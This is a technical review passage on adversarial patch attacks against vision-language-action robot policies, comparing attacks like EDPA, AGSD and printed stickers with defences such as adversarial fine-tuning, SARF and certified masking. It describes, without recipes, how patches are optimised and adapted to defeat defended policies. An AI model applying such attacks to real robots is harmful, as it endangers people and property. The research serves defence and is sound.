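Tae and Lee's patch stopped π0 even though the third-person camera had a clean view, so a second camera doesn't guarantee protection. It could still help against weaker attacks, as Xu and colleagues suggested when they found two-camera policies harder to disrupt than OpenVLA. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a second clean view helps by patching OpenVLA-OFT's two views one at a time and then together.

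### Cameras in training and cameras in use

Training a policy on images from many cameras is different from running the robot with several cameras. Varied training changes the policy's weights, so any benefit remains when the robot has only one camera. A second camera during operation gives the policy another view of the same moment, which can help even if the policy was trained on only one camera arrangement.

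The real-robot tests in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* isolate the effect of training by giving the policies only one scene image, with the wrist image masked. The policies had learned three tabletop tasks from demonstrations recorded simultaneously by three cameras. After ordinary training on all three cameras, the robot succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from familiar camera positions and 48 of 90 from new ones. Training the policy to choose the same action from different views raised successes from new positions to 67 of 90. By contrast, OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO uses two cameras, but its fine-tuning data contains only one arrangement of them.

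A wrist camera can make a policy look as if it had learned to cope with new viewpoints. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) compared a model that had a wrist camera with a similar one that had only a scene camera. Their normal success rates were five points apart, but when the scene camera moved, the scene-only model's success rate fell from 93.2% to 26.0%, a drop nearly fifty points larger than the other model's.

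An attacker can cancel the benefit of a second camera by patching that view too, but any benefit from varied training would remain even with every view patched.

### Two patches do more than their separate effects suggest

Zhang and colleagues made a separate EDPA patch for each view of OpenVLA-OFT and ran 500 attempts per condition. The table gives the undefended policies' success rates in per cent. The last column shows the rate expected if the effects of the two patches multiplied.

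| Suite | No patch | Third-person view patched | Wrist view patched | Both patched | Both, if losses multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.2 | 88.8 | 61.4 | 22.2 | 56 |
| Long | 93.2 | 68.4 | 48.2 | 10.0 | 35 |

Each row describes one policy with one set of weights, so training data cannot explain differences within a row. On Goal, the third-person patch alone does little harm to OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA has only that camera, and EDPA cut its success on Goal from 79.2% to zero in the same study. The wrist camera may not account for the whole difference between the policies, because OpenVLA-OFT also receives readings of the robot's own state and predicts actions in chunks. But the two policies share their pretraining, so more varied pretraining data cannot explain any of the difference.

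The multiplied figures assume that each patch spoils the same share of attempts whether or not the other is present. On Goal, the third-person patch preserves 88.8/97.2, or 91.4%, of the normal successes, and the wrist patch preserves 61.4/97.2, or 63.2%. Together they should leave

$$97.2\% \times 0.914 \times 0.632 \approx 56\%$$

The same calculation for Long gives 93.2% × 0.734 × 0.517, or about 35%. The observed rate is less than half the expected rate on Goal and less than a third of it on Long.

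If the two patches didn't reinforce each other, success would be lowest when each made entirely different attempts fail. The losses would then add up, leaving 53.0% success on Goal and 23.4% on Long. The observed rates are lower, so roughly 31% of attempts on Goal and 13% on Long must have failed only because both patches were present.

The most likely reason is that both cameras show the gripper and the object for much of a task, so a clean view can help the policy correct an error caused by the patched one. A second patch corrupts the information needed for that correction.

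Another possibility is that a task tolerates errors up to a certain size. Suppose the gripper can be 15 millimetres off and still grasp a bowl. If one patch shifts it by 8 millimetres and the other by 10, neither causes a failure alone, but together they shift it by 18 and the grasp fails. This would happen even if the policy never used one view to correct the other. Putting two patches in the same view would help distinguish the two explanations, because the other camera would stay clean.

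Some of the damage on Long may also come from the patches covering parts of the picture. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with noise patches, but when Xu and colleagues put noise patches in both views, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by about 2 points on Goal and 23 on Long.

The second camera therefore helps against EDPA when the attacker patches only one view, especially the third-person view. Most of the benefit disappears when both views contain patches. The 22.2% and 10.0% may not be the worst case, because Zhang and colleagues optimised the two patches separately, and patches optimised together might do more damage.

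The number of patched views may also explain some of the disagreement about how well π0 resists EDPA. Xu and colleagues, who patched both views, measured a larger performance loss than Tae and Lee, who patched only the wrist view. The studies also used different patch sizes and numbers of updates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patching a second view.

### How much a policy can do with one good view

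A second camera is a complete backup only if the policy can finish its tasks with either view alone. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested this without adversarial patches, by removing one view or replacing it with a constant image or a copy of the other view. In other tests, the experimenters kept both views but made one stale by delaying it, freezing it or replaying old images. They also edited one view so that the two cameras showed an object in different places. The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent. LaWAM is a world action model.

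| Policy | Normal | Third-person view only | Wrist view only | Third-person view stale | Wrist view stale | Object in conflicting places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 10.9 | 46.5 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 7.6 | 48.8 | 32.9 | 21.2 | 47.2 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 2.2 | 43.3 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 52.5 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 35.0 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 46.3 |

With only the third-person view, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 15.3% of attempts. With both views and an EDPA patch in the wrist view, it succeeded in 61.4% of attempts on Goal and 48.2% on Long. The suites don't match exactly, but the gap suggests that the policy still uses the patched wrist image, most of which is intact, rather than relying only on the clean third-person view. A stronger patch that made the whole wrist image useless could therefore lower the success rate much further, even with the third-person view clean.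 That would fit Tae and Lee's result on π0.

π0.5 had the most varied training data of the three VLA policies, including recordings from robots with four cameras, yet it did worst with only the third-person view. Its pretraining evidently did not teach it to work without its wrist camera, or fine-tuning on LIBERO's two views undid what it had learned.

An accurate view also doesn't reliably override a misleading one. When one camera showed an object in the wrong position and the other showed it in the right one, all four policies failed about half the time. On a real Franka arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal attempts at each of two tasks. When the experimenters hid the target from the third-person view but left it visible to the wrist camera, the policy succeeded three times at one task and never at the other. With the third-person view blacked out, it succeeded once in 20 attempts.

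*CoRe-VLA* (2026) describes a related problem, in which policies fail when cameras are moved, and attributes most of the failures to a breakdown in coordination between views. Its remedy redraws the images to match the combination of views used in training, without changing the policy. This supports the idea that policies learn to use a particular pair of views together, rather than as interchangeable sources.

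Most of the evidence suggests that policies on single-arm tasks depend more on the wrist camera. In *AnyCamVLA* (2026), moving π0.5's wrist camera cut success to as little as 28.6%, while moving its third-person camera cut it to 49.0%. But LaWAM depends more on the third-person view, and *MaskVLA* (2026) describes OpenVLA-OFT as relying too heavily on the main camera in two-armed tasks. The paper attributes this partly to pretraining on one arm and one view, which gives some support to the idea that camera variety in pretraining matters. The best camera view to attack may therefore depend on the policy and the task.

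Varying the appearance of the training images does not necessarily change a policy's dependence on the wrist camera. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) reports results for robot policies trained on images with altered appearance. Masking the wrist camera lowered success by 56.2 points when both views had the same alterations in training. The loss was within about a point of that when each view had its own alterations.

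### Can one object attack both cameras?

In the two-view tests, the experimenters pasted a different patch into each image. A real attacker who puts a single sticker on the table has a harder problem, because the third-person camera sees the sticker from a fixed distance and angle, while the wrist camera sees it from a new position at every step. A sticker that appears 50 pixels wide to the wrist camera from 40 centimetres away appears about 100 pixels wide from 20 centimetres and covers about four times the area. It may also rotate in the image, disappear behind the gripper or leave the frame.

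Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera view because they could not work out where the same patch should appear in both views as the robot moved. They acknowledge that separate patches do not fully reflect physical conditions and that this may have made their attack less effective. But pasting also helps the attacker, because each patch has to work in only one view and never shrinks or disappears. The closest physical equivalent would be two stickers, one in the scene and one on the gripper where the wrist camera always sees it.

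Flat patches work less well when the viewpoint changes. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a 100% failure rate with a flat patch, which fell to 67.4% when the camera angle varied and 63.4% when objects rotated. When they optimised the colours of an object's whole surface using many views, failure rates stayed between about 81% and 88% under such changes. On a real arm, their printed objects caused failure in about 67% of attempts, compared with 41% to 51% for ordinary flat patches. That arm had only one camera, so the real-world tests don't show whether an object can attack two views at once.

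In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) repainted a plate or a bowl in simulation. They used the object's position and each camera's position to draw it correctly in every view the policy received. OpenVLA received one view and π0.5 received two. The attacker's program adjusted a single texture so that the policy would command the arm to move upwards. Each texture had to work in all ten tasks of a suite. The table gives percentage success rates over 100 attempts.

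| Policy and suite | Normal | Plate, random noise | Plate, optimised | Bowl, random noise | Bowl, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 84 | 80 | 53 | 53 | 25 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 80 | 67 | 58 | 62 | 29 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 99 | 97 | 33 | 98 | 40 |
| π0.5, Goal | 97 | 97 | 77 | 95 | 72 |

One object can therefore seriously harm a two-camera policy. The tests with random textures show that the change in appearance alone did not cause π0.5's losses. On Spatial, the plate hurt π0.5 more than it hurt OpenVLA, despite π0.5's second camera and more varied training data. On Goal, π0.5 lost much less. Dai and colleagues did not test each view separately, so most of the harm could still come through one camera. The simulator also drew Liu, Lin and colleagues' patch correctly in both views. That patch, placed under the target object, made π0 fail most of its attempts.

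Zhang and colleagues also tested printed EDPA patches against π0 on a real PiPER tabletop arm with two cameras. They made 100 attempts at each of four tasks, varying object positions and camera viewpoints. Average success fell from 68.0% to 20.3%, a relative loss of 70%. They do not report which views contained a patch, so the result can't show whether a single sticker worked through both cameras. They also did not include a printed noise pattern for comparison. Still, having two cameras, and wrist images in pretraining, did not protect π0 from printed patches.

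### Losing the use of a view

Zhang and colleagues mention "view collapse", a failure that can occur when developers train a multi-view policy on attacked images to make it robust. They cite Waseda, Kurita and Echizen's *Does Adversarial Training Improve Generalization in Multi-View VLAs?* (2026), which also proposes a way to reduce the problem.

The term suggests that the policy comes to depend on one view and largely ignores the other. Training could plausibly encourage this. If the patches in one view are more disruptive, the easiest way to reduce errors may be to give that view less influence rather than to learn to ignore its patches. The policy would then look robust to patches in the neglected view but have little to fall back on if an attacker patched the other.

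To reduce reliance on the main camera, MaskVLA hides that view at random during fine-tuning, so the policy must also learn to use the others. A similar step might help prevent view collapse, but hiding a view teaches a policy to cope with missing information, not with a patch that pushes its actions in a harmful direction.

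## Training on patched images

Hiding a camera view, changing the lighting and filming in new homes all vary the training data, but none of them exposes the policy to an adversarial patch. The direct remedy is to paste patches into the training images. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with one kind of ordinary variety under the same conditions.

They trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT further on the same number of images for the same number of steps, varying only how they altered the images. They trained one version on images with altered light and colour, and another on images with EDPA patches at random positions. In the test, new EDPA patches appeared in both camera views, and the retrained policy took over from the original shortly after the patch began to affect the robot's actions. Without retraining, the robot succeeded in 7.7% of attempts on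 Long and 21.4% on Goal. Training on altered light and colour left both rates unchanged, while training on patches raised them to 48.7% and 85.7%.

Each test used fewer than 30 episodes, but chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this wide. The comparison shows that a policy can train on many altered images without getting any better at resisting patches. It doesn't settle whether more diverse training data would help, because altering light and colour is different from adding robots or camera viewpoints.

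### Teaching the encoder to ignore a patch

Xu and colleagues proposed a defence alongside EDPA, which they call adversarial fine-tuning. It retrains only the visual encoder, using a loss with two parts:

$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[0.5\,\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|^2+0.5\,\|E(x')-E_0(x)\|^2\right]$$

$E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ is the one being trained, $x$ is a clean image and $x'$ is the same image with a patch. The first part keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second pulls the features of the patched image towards those of the clean one. If both parts were zero, the language model would receive exactly the features it was trained on, with or without a patch, and would not need retraining.

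At each training step, the program improves the patch slightly and then adjusts the encoder to resist it. Every 1,000 steps, it replaces the patch with random noise and starts again. Without these restarts, the encoder might learn to ignore only one particular pattern. But the restarts also limit each training patch to about 1,000 updates, whereas the patches in Xu and colleagues' attacks received 50,000.

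The table gives OpenVLA's average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |

With the retrained encoder, random noise does no more harm than having no patch, but optimised patches still cause many failures. EDPA makes the policy fail 53% of the tasks it would otherwise complete, and UADA 70%. Protection is weakest on the longest tasks. Under EDPA, the failure rate is 39.4% on Spatial and 91.2% on Long.

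UADA may do more damage because it searches for feature changes that move the arm, whereas the defence's loss treats all feature changes alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because UPA also works through the entire policy and does less damage than EDPA.

Xu and colleagues report that this training raised the failure rate without a patch by 1.6 points on average (the rounded figures in the table give 1.5). Failures rose by 3.8 points on Spatial and 5.3 on Object but fell by 4.1 on Goal. Another drawback is that a training patch sometimes covers an object the robot needs. The loss then trains the encoder to reproduce the features of the hidden object, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge could harm the encoder.

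### Protecting attention as well as features

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), an attack that works despite this defence. AGSD optimises a patch mainly to attract the attention of the parts of the network that produce actions. Smaller terms in the objective disrupt the image features and their match with the instruction, much as EDPA does. OpenVLA with the retrained encoder failed in 96.6% of attempts under AGSD.

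Their own defence, SARF, also changes only the encoder. It uses the original policy's response to clean images as a reference and adds three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SARF}} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$ grows when the features point in a different direction from the reference. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ grows when the action-producing parts distribute their attention differently over the image, for example by shifting it from the bowl to the patch. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$ compares how similar pairs of cells are, with more weight on cells that matter to the instruction.

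After retraining with SARF, OpenVLA's average failure rate was 28.6% under AGSD, an adaptive attack on the retrained policy, compared with 23.5% without a patch. On Spatial, dropping the attention penalty raised the failure rate from 17.0% to 87.5%, almost as high as the 90.2% with Xu and colleagues' method. Matching features alone is evidently not enough to stop this attack.

The result is impressive, but AGSD is a favourable test for SARF because its main term attacks attention, which SARF protects most strongly. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a way to disturb the actions without attacking attention. SARF also held failures to between 26% and 27.4% under UADA, UPA and EDPA, but the study describes only the AGSD patches as remade against the defended policy. The failure rates it reports for Xu and colleagues' method under these older attacks match those in the earlier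 paper to the decimal, so they probably come from that paper and not from a new test.

On a real PiPER arm, a printed AGSD patch cut average success on three tasks from 72% to 23%. SARF raised success to 65%, and Xu and colleagues' method raised it to 40.7%. All three policies faced the same patch, so the patch was not adapted to either defense.

### Adding one task's defence to another task's policy

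Adversarial fine-tuning takes tens of thousands of training steps, and a developer with many specialised policies would have to repeat it for each one. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SARF, tested whether a defence learned on some tasks could protect a policy for other tasks.

They retrained the encoders of OpenVLA-OFT's separate Spatial and Object policies with Xu and colleagues' method, then subtracted each encoder's old weights from its new ones to get the weight changes, $\Delta_1$ for Spatial and $\Delta_2$ for Object. They added these changes to the encoders of the Goal and Long policies, which had not been trained on patched images. This is possible because all four encoders have the same design and started from the same weights.

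The obvious way to combine two lists of changes is to average them, but averaging shrinks them when they disagree. Two arrows of length 10 at right angles have an average of length 7.1. The Spatial and Object changes are nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity is 0.09), and the length of their average is 7.8, although the two have a mean length of 10.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average and restore the length:

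$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \frac{r}{\|\bar{\Delta}\|}\,\bar{\Delta}, \qquad r = \frac{\|\Delta_1\|+\|\Delta_2\|}{2}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the plain average. In this case, the formula multiplies it by about 1.35.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, with EDPA patches in both camera views. "Fixed" patches were optimised against the undefended policy and "adaptive" patches against the policy in that row, both for 50,000 steps.

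| Defence | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Changes from Spatial only | 87.2 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Plain average | 76.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Rescaled average | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Retraining on the suite itself | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

A defence learned on one suite carries over surprisingly well to another. Rescaling helps a good deal, and the combined changes come close to retraining on the target suite. They also barely affect success without a patch, which stayed at 97.2% on Goal and fell from 93.2% to 92.4% on Long. But larger changes can hurt. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the plain average, success under fixed patches fell to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and the policies also did worse on clean images.

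The defences protected less well against adaptive attacks. On Long, the rescaled changes had raised success by 69.4 points against fixed patches, but 32.8 of those points were lost when the attacker made new patches. Retraining on the suite itself lost even more. Much of the apparent protection on Long therefore came from a mismatch between the patch and the changed policy. Even these figures may overstate the protection, because the attacker optimised the two views' patches separately.

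The method also worked on π0. Under fixed patches, the defence lifted its success rate on Goal to 89.8%, compared with 49.6% for the undefended policy. On Long, the two rates were 71.4% and 32.8%. Without a patch, its success rate on Long fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. In physical trials with π0 on a PiPER arm, each policy received changes learned on two other tasks. Average success under printed EDPA patches rose from 20.3% to 45.8%, while retraining on the task itself gave 48.5%. The undefended policy succeeded in 68.0% of trials without a patch, so the defence recovered about half of the lost successes, again against patches made for the undefended policy.

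### Variety of attacks, tasks or robots

Zhang and colleagues also tested on OpenVLA whether defences hold up against an attack they were not trained on. On Goal, a policy retrained on EDPA patches succeeded in 60.4% of attempts under EDPA but only 2.8% under AGSD. With SARF, the rates were 74.6% and 73.0%.

Combining defences from two suites did not close this gap. Under AGSD, the rescaled changes from EDPA training gave 2.0% success, and those from SARF gave 71.8%. A policy that receives a defence from other tasks evidently has the same weaknesses as that defence. Using a second suite strengthened the defence against the attack it was built for but did not extend it to other attacks.

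This suggests that the choice of attacks in training matters more than the choice of tasks. However, SARF differs from the EDPA-based method in both its loss and its images, and the loss may explain its broader protection. Training with Xu and colleagues' loss on a mixture of EDPA and AGSD patches would separate the effects of the loss and the images. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues trained policies on a mixture of attacks, including simulated lasers, projected light and ultrasound, and report better robustness with no drop in performance on clean data. These attacks disturb the sensors directly, so the results are only weak evidence about patches.

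None of these experiments varied the robot. The simulated policies all controlled a Panda arm, and the physical ones all controlled a PiPER. An easy first test would be to use the weight-change method to learn a defence on one arm, then add it to a policy for another arm that began from the same model. If the protection carried over, developers would not need patched images from every robot. If it didn't, adversarial training might need to include a variety of robots, even though ordinary recordings of those robots had given little protection.

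### Lessons from image classification

The hope that more data will make networks harder to attack is older in image classification than in robotics. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved for a simple statistical model that learning to classify correctly under attack can take far more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs, whatever the training method. They found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets.

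Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 faint clues, but has seen so few examples that it misreads many of them. On ordinary images, the mistakes largely cancel. But an attacker can alter every clue at once, and the misread ones give the attacker influence over the result while adding nothing to accuracy. Training on more examples reduces the number of misread clues.

This result means that a method designed to produce robust classifiers may need a lot of data. It doesn't show that a lot of data makes ordinary training robust, which would have to be true for the diversity hypothesis for robots to hold.

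The extra data need not be labelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts. A simple version of the idea is

$$P(\text{wrong under attack}) \;\leq\; P(\text{wrong without attack}) + P(\text{attack changes the answer})$$

Measuring the last term doesn't require knowing the right answer, so unlabelled images can be used to reduce it. Zhai and colleagues added such images to adversarial training and improved robustness on two standard collections of small images.

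Xu and colleagues' loss also needs no recorded actions or successful demonstrations, because it compares an image's features with and without a patch. A developer could apply it to footage from many robots and cameras, including plain video. Varied data might help much more when used this way than in ordinary training, but the robot experiments so far have not tested this.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more training data can raise or lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered images. It also cites a proof that more data can widen the accuracy gap between robust and standard models. A robot policy trained on a larger adversarial dataset would therefore need testing on ordinary tasks, both with and without patches.

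### Defences that leave the training data alone

Other defences, like Wang, Xu and Li's check of the picture against the joint sensors, work while the robot is running. RECLAIM, from Zhu and colleagues, tries nine edits on each region of the camera image where the policy's attention looks suspicious, including blurring the region, painting it grey and filling it in from its surroundings. It scores each edit by how much attention leaves the region and how much more certain the policy becomes about its next action. If blurring cut a region's share of the attention from 30% to 6%, the reduction would be 80%. RECLAIM also requires an edit to leave attention on the rest of the image similar to what a different type of edit leaves, which helps to avoid erasing something useful.

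The same settings worked against several attacks, raising task success from 3.3% to 53.8% under EDPA, from zero to 54.6% under UPA-RFAS and from 8.8% to 38.3% under UPA. On another policy, NORA, task success under UADA rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%. Zhu and colleagues made all the patches beforehand, so an attacker who took the edits into account might do better.

RECLAIM also has drawbacks. On Long, it lowered success from 50% to 30% without a patch, and from 53.3% to 28.3% with a harmless grey square in view. The average control step took 549 milliseconds instead of 265, and each full search for a new edit took nearly six seconds.

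Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (*Detect and Suppress*, 2026) intervene inside the network instead. They found an internal feature of π0.5 that becomes active when a UADA patch is in view, and weakened it whenever a detector detected the patch. When the patch appeared ten times per attempt, this raised success on Long from 26.0% to 32.4%, still far below the 54.4% without a patch. Using the patch's exact timing instead of the detector gave 29.2%, so better detection would probably not help much, and the damage seems to spread well beyond one feature.

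None of these results rules out a better attack. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee that holds for any patch up to a fixed size, whatever its pattern. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one must fully cover the patch, wherever it is. The program computes an action with one mask in place, then recomputes it with each of the other masks added in turn. If the action barely changes each time, it must be close to what the policy would have done with the patch fully covered.

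In simulation, four policies averaged 83.5% to 94% success under patch attacks, though one of them, OpenVLA, first needed further training on masked images. The policies both succeeded and met the guarantee at every decision in 61.8% to 94% of attempts. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten attempts without a patch, four with one, and six when the defence was added, but only three of those six met the guarantee. The guarantee covers the actions, not the success of the task. With 64 masks, checking every pair could take over 4,000 runs of the policy for one decision, although the program usually stops early.

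### Damage that outlasts the patch

After a patch's influence is removed, the robot is still where the attack left it. To measure how much this matters, Wu and colleagues saved the simulator's state during an attack, removed the patch, and let the same undefended policy continue for its remaining steps. Standard LIBERO snapshots omit some details, such as the gripper's internal command, so the team first extended them until a resumed attempt matched the original exactly.

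For comparison, they disturbed other attempts with a noise patch or with random errors added to the actions. These errors were as large as those the EDPA patch had caused, and their direction either changed each time or stayed the same. The table shows how often OpenVLA-OFT still completed the task after each disturbance had continued for five more action chunks (two seconds) from when the patch first affected its actions.

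| Disturbance | Long (%) | Goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Noise patch | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Errors in changing directions | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Errors in one direction | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| EDPA patch | 36.2 | 39.3 |

The patch leaves the robot in a much worse position than ordinary errors of the same size. This complicates the idea that patches do harm mainly by pushing steadily in one direction. The patch's errors were consistent from one chunk to the next, but equally large errors in a fixed random direction did far less lasting damage. The particular direction probably matters too, though Wu and colleagues did not identify what makes it so harmful. The robots ran out of steps before they could finish, but they had not knocked anything out of the workspace.

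The policy retrained on patched images also did worse when it took over later. When it took over after five chunks instead of one, its success rate fell from 48.7% to 21.8% on Long and from 85.7% to 45.2% on Goal. A defence that runs alongside the policy therefore has to react within a second or so. RECLAIM searches for new edits only every 20 control steps, or one second in these simulations, so a patch that appeared just after one search could do lasting damage before the next.
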